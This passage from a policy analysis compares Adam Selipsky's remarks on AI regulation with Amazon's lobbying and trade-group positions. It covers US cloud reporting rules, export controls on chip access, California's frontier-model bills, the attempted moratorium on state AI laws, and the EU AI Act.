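AWS filed its own comment while Selipsky was still in charge. *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (Friedman, 2024) reported that AWS called the identity rule ineffective and warned that it could drive customers to foreign providers or to less secure on-premises computers. AWS also thought the rule would take resources away from better ways of fighting abuse. This is direct evidence of the company's position, though not of Selipsky's own words. The joint letter is weaker evidence about Amazon because the associations wrote for their members in general, without naming them.

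Commerce had proposed to exempt providers from the identity checks if they ran a good programme for detecting and stopping abuse. The associations wanted Commerce to make such programmes the main approach instead. This is close to Selipsky's reliance on an acceptable use policy, since both deal with customers' behaviour. Both have the same weakness with training, which can look entirely innocent. CCIA noted that the exemption would not have covered the AI reports.

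In the CCIA joint letter, the associations also asked Commerce to split the proposal in two, rework the AI reports and consider limiting them to "countries of concern". That limit would have exempted the French company in the example. It would also have roughly applied Selipsky's principle, using a customer's country as a proxy for its intentions.

### Cloud reporting after the order

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This removed the instruction behind the training reports. The identity checks were separately based on the 2021 order, so the rescission did not automatically end them, but no final version of the 2024 proposal is known.

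In June 2026 Trump signed an order that asks developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's list of tasks under the order includes no reporting duty for cloud providers.

The government has instead addressed cloud access through export controls, the rules on selling sensitive technology abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 aimed to limit China's use of offshore data centres, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, issued a new rule on remote access to advanced chips. Customers could otherwise avoid restrictions on buying chips by renting them in a third country, according to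 the bureau's announcement (BIS, 2026).

The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying customers with American headquarters. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the change as much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres abroad.

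The new licence requirement for data centres has no threshold of 10^26 operations, and it can apply to a company that trains no models. But an operator can't tell whether it needs a licence unless it knows who its large customers are and who ultimately owns them, so the requirement indirectly brings back some identity checking. For the customers it covers, the rule is stricter than the reporting Commerce proposed in 2024, because the operator must get permission rather than only give notice. It also concentrates on particular countries and leaves most foreign customers alone, much as the trade associations had asked.

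## How his comments compare with Amazon's lobbying in the United States and Europe

Amazon published a policy statement on AI regulation in early 2024, while Selipsky still ran AWS. The statement was more specific than his public remarks. An important difference was that Selipsky talked about governments making rules for models, while Amazon wanted them to regulate particular uses of AI.

### Amazon's 2024 policy statement

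Amazon wanted the federal government to take the lead, "to avoid a patchwork of state regulations". State legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills that year. Amazon also wanted the United States to take a "sectoral, risk-based" approach. Each regulator would handle AI in its own field, so the agency that approves medical devices would also regulate the AI inside them, and the rules would be stricter for uses that could do more harm. Amazon was most concerned with uses that could affect people's health, safety or civil rights.

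| What Amazon asked for | Closest known remark by Selipsky |
|---|---|
| One federal policy instead of many state laws | Told Patel that national governments "need to lead on this"; nothing on state laws |
| Rules by sector and by the risk of each use | Nothing on sectors; mentioned models "of a certain size or complexity" |
| Safeguards that leave room for innovation | Made the same request to Fox Business |
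| Rules that make other companies act responsibly | Said AWS could not solve the problem alone, but not that rivals should be bound |
| Cooperation between policymakers and industry | Said so on Decoder and to the Associated Press |
| Alignment with Japan, the UK and Australia | Mentioned Amazon's work in UK forums; nothing on aligning rules |

The real difference is in the second row. Selipsky had suggested that the most capable models might need independent testing, a rule that would apply to the model itself, however people used it. Amazon's statement doesn't mention this kind of testing.

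Regulating uses of AI makes sense in many cases. The same model can plan a dinner or screen job applicants, and only the second use seems to need special rules. But some dangers aren't specific to a sector. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the user probably wouldn't be a company that a regulator supervises. Regulating uses also suits AWS commercially, because more of the burden falls on the banks and hospitals that use its services.

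Amazon was clearer than Selipsky about binding law. It said it was committed to developing AI responsibly and that "regulation should require others to do the same". Selipsky never made this point about competitors, though his argument depended on it.

Much of this position predated his interviews. In late 2022 Foster, as AWS's director of AI policy, argued in *Protecting Consumers and Promoting Innovation* that any regulation must separate high-risk uses from the great majority that pose little or no risk. In September 2023 Diya Wynn, who led AWS's work on responsible AI, asked in Tech Brew's *How AWS helps companies manage AI responsibly* how to write legislation that "does not restrict access and the ability to innovate". Selipsky warned Fox Business about stifling innovation a few weeks later, so he was probably repeating a company line. Wynn also made the useful point, which Selipsky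 didn't, that the first laws would be imperfect, so legislators should include a way to revise them.

### What the federal filings show

Amazon spent $17.8 million on federal lobbying in 2023 and $17.6 million in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). Only Meta spent more in 2024. OpenSecrets' *Client Profile* gives a higher figure for 2023, $19.86 million, because it adds about $2 million from subsidiaries, including $1.28 million from AWS. A shareholder proposal in PRI's *Payments for lobbying at AMAZON.COM* also gives a higher figure for 2024, $19.14 million, probably for the same reason.

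These totals don't show how much Amazon spent on AI lobbying, because a company reports one amount for the quarter and lists the subjects it lobbied on without dividing the money among them. Amazon's *Lobbying Report* (2024), which covers the first quarter, lists 23 subject areas, including postal rates, drones, food benefits and cannabis reform. It mentions AI once, in a list of cybersecurity topics, and names no bill on AI safety. The AWS figure doesn't separate out AI lobbying either, because AWS has an interest in government cloud contracts as well as AI rules.

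By the last quarter of 2024 Amazon was naming five AI bills, according to the text copied in a blog post, Shearlings Plowed's *A "Later-Gram"* (2025):

- the Future of AI Innovation Act, on standards and a federal AI safety institute
- the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, on transparency and certification for higher-risk systems
- the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, on labelling AI-generated content
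- the National AI Commission Act, which would have set up a commission to recommend rules
- the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to computing power and data

Members of Congress introduced three of the five bills in 2023, but Amazon did not name them in its filing for early 2024. This suggests that Amazon's interest grew during the year, not just the number of bills. The filings don't show whether Amazon supported or opposed any of the bills.

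A year later, Amazon's *Lobbying Report* (2026) listed $4.59 million in lobbying spending for the last quarter of 2025. It again named the CREATE AI Act, along with a bill on competition in the Defense Department's purchases of AI and cloud services. Both bills matter to AWS because it sells computing power, so some of what looks like lobbying on AI policy may be mostly about sales.

The federal totals also leave out a lot. Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* (2025) reports $17.73 million for federal lobbying in 2025 and another $9.66 million for government relations in the states and Washington, D.C. It also lists hundreds of outside organisations that Amazon paid at least $10,000 each, many of which lobby on its behalf. Amazon says it "may not agree with all the positions" these organisations take, so their letters are only weak evidence of its own views.

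### Trade groups and California's frontier-model bills

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to assess and reduce the risk of catastrophic harm. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters, including AWS, to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model, and to be able to shut down the machines those customers were using. These duties were closer to the policing Selipsky had objected to than the Biden administration's reporting proposal was.

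In March 2024, while Selipsky still ran AWS, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote to state senators that the bill would "limit competition and slow innovation". The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet also opposed it, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Amazon is a member of TechNet, as SOMO's *The United States* notes. The committee's staff disagreed, writing that the bill would not create exorbitant costs for startups and that basic risk assessments were the "bare minimum" to expect of the industry.

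That August, NetChoice (2024) and seven other organisations asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. They argued that some of its requirements went further than the EU AI Act and that California should not follow Europe's "tech-skeptical lead". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wrote to Newsom to oppose it. Amazon's list of payments for 2025 includes seven of the eight groups on the joint letter. But the list covers the year after the letter, and it also includes Public Knowledge and the Consumer Federation of America, which often criticise large technology companies.

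Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The following year he signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It omits the duty that SB 1047 would have placed on operators of computing clusters. Whether or not cloud companies influenced this change, the law now places responsibility on developers, as Selipsky thought it should.

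Anthropic supported SB 53, according to a later California State Assembly analysis. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, while TechNet, the California Chamber and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators made changes. Legislators had already cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted risk assessments of models used only inside a company from public disclosure. Amazon had invested in Anthropic but also paid trade groups that opposed the bill. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. Amazon is not known to have taken a public position of its own on SB 1047 or any of the three laws.

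### The attempt to freeze state laws

There is better evidence that Amazon was involved in the campaign to stop states from regulating AI at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax bill. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google and other companies then pressed the Senate to keep the ban, according to unnamed sources in Financial Times reporting summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. Chip Pickering, head of the trade group INCOMPAS, openly lobbied for the ban on behalf of members including Amazon.

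Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reported that companies had largely left the fight to trade groups. It quoted a Microsoft executive who supported a single standard, but nobody from Amazon. The two accounts differ on how directly Amazon took part, but neither suggests that the company objected.

In 2024 Amazon had asked for federal AI rules to replace state ones. The tax bill's ban on state AI rules would have given it only half of that, because the bill created no federal rules. A coalition of 140 organisations warned that a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and not be held accountable. That warning was probably too strong by late June, when Senator Ted Cruz released a version that let states keep general laws, such as consumer protection, that also apply to AI. The objection to replacing state AI rules with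 nothing still held. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that sought a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a nationwide framework. WLF (2026), the blog of the Washington Legal Foundation, argues that overriding state laws will require this kind of bipartisan compromise. The foundation is also on Amazon's payment list. The draft act is closer in form to Amazon's 2024 request than the tax-bill ban was, but Amazon's view of it is not known.

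### How the EU AI Act divides responsibility

The EU AI Act became law in 2024. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk:

- **Prohibited:** a few practices, such as social scoring and using AI to exploit people's vulnerabilities.
- **High risk:** systems used in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing, and safety components of regulated products. Their makers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight.
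- **Limited risk:** systems such as chatbots and deepfake generators, which mainly have to make clear that AI is involved.
- **Minimal risk:** everything else, with almost no new duties.

The EU AI Act is also risk-based, but unlike Amazon's preferred approach, it covers most sectors in one law and regulates models directly. Developers of general-purpose models (roughly, foundation models) must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses "systemic risk".

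The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's order. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

The Act puts most of its duties on "providers", meaning those who develop an AI system or model and put it on the market under their own name, rather than cloud providers as such. Anthropic is the provider of the Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, and Amazon is the provider of its own models. A bank that uses a system to judge loan applications is a "deployer", which has its own duties, such as human oversight.

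These roles can change. A customer that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A customer that heavily retrains a general-purpose model can also take on the duties of a provider, and the European Commission's guidelines suggest a cut-off of a third of the computation used to train the original. AWS could also have to give technical information to customers who build high-risk systems with its tools. But AWS doesn't become responsible for a model just by renting out the computers.

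This is very close to the division Selipsky described to Patel in August 2023. Amazon's allies cited the law as a warning to California, but it treats cloud companies much as he wanted.

### What Amazon wanted from Europe

Selipsky gave most of his interviews while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament backed duties for foundation models. In November France, Germany and Italy pushed for developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached a deal in December. Selipsky told Patel that AWS was spending time with legislators in Europe, but he is not known to have commented on the Act. There is also no known public statement of how Amazon wanted the negotiators to divide duties between developers, cloud providers and customers. The final text suits Selipsky's argument, but his interviews are not enough to infer Amazon's position.

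Amazon's 2024 statement contains an indirect criticism. In it, Amazon urged American officials to tell trading partners that there was an alternative to a "one-size-fits-all approach", and left the EU off its list of countries to work with.

Amazon nevertheless signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in the summer of 2025, as did Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta refused. The code, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the law. Developers have to meet their legal duties whether or not they sign, so Amazon's decision is evidence that it was willing to work within the law, but not that it approved of it.

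That December Sasha Rubel, an AWS head of AI policy, criticised Europe's rules more openly in ITPro's *Responsibility and innovation are not opposites*. She compared overregulation of AI to Britain's nineteenth-century "red flag" laws, which limited early cars to 2mph in towns and required someone to walk ahead with a flag. She called for industry, academia, government and civil society to develop simpler, risk-based rules together and align them across countries.

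Her main evidence was a survey that AWS paid Strand Partners to carry out. It found that 68% of organisations in the EU didn't understand their obligations under the Act, and that companies unsure about compliance invested up to 30% less in technology. Low investment may be a cause of that uncertainty rather than a result, since companies that invest little in technology have less reason to learn the rules.

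Rubel's figure on cost is also hard to interpret. ITPro reported that compliance took about 40% of IT spending at "some enterprises", while Linehan, in *Europe’s AI problem isn’t technology but policy*, wrote that "many" were spending up to that much. The AI Act's high-risk duties had not yet started to apply, so the Act can't account for most of that spending. The confusion seems real, but it supports clearer rules at least as much as lighter ones.

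In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the high-risk duties, some to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028. Rubel's call for simplification fits with a delay, but she did not ask for one in that interview, and Amazon's position on the amendment is not known.

### Whether Amazon's line hardened

Amazon's bluntest comment came from Steve Schmidt, chief security officer of Amazon and AWS, who told Bloomberg News in June 2025 that "the tension with regulation of any kind is that it tends to retard progress" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Security Chief Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation*, 2025). He said Amazon preferred to "let the industry figure out what the right standards are", with customers driving the choice.

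Selipsky had worried about badly designed rules, whereas Schmidt complained about regulation "of any kind". Selipsky also said governments should lead, while Schmidt said industry should. In 2024, Amazon had asked for regulation that would bind other companies. Schmidt's comment and the campaign against state laws together make it look as if Amazon had moved from wanting light regulation to wanting very little.

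But Schmidt's comments are weak evidence that Amazon changed its policy. He runs security, not public policy, and he may have been thinking mainly of technical standards, which industry often does write. PYMNTS's *Amazon Executive Says Government Regulation of AI Could Limit Progress* points out that he spoke as the Senate was considering the ban on state AI laws. Trump had also rescinded Biden's order by then, so an executive had much less reason to sound keen on regulation in 2025 than at the White House in 2023.

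AWS's policy staff changed their message much less. Rubel's call for government, industry and academia to work together is nearly the same as Selipsky's answer to the Associated Press in 2023, and she emphasizes risk, as Foster did in 2022. Rubel said in AI Magazine's *The AI Interview* (2026) that AI development was "outpacing regulatory frameworks", and also argued for building safety into systems from the start.

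Amazon probably kept the same broad preferences while some of its executives became blunter about them. The ban on state laws is the best reason to doubt this. Amazon's lobbyists were following the 2024 statement if they pushed for the ban as a step towards federal rules. But if they would have been content to have no state or federal rules, the company had dropped the part of its position that most resembled Selipsky's.
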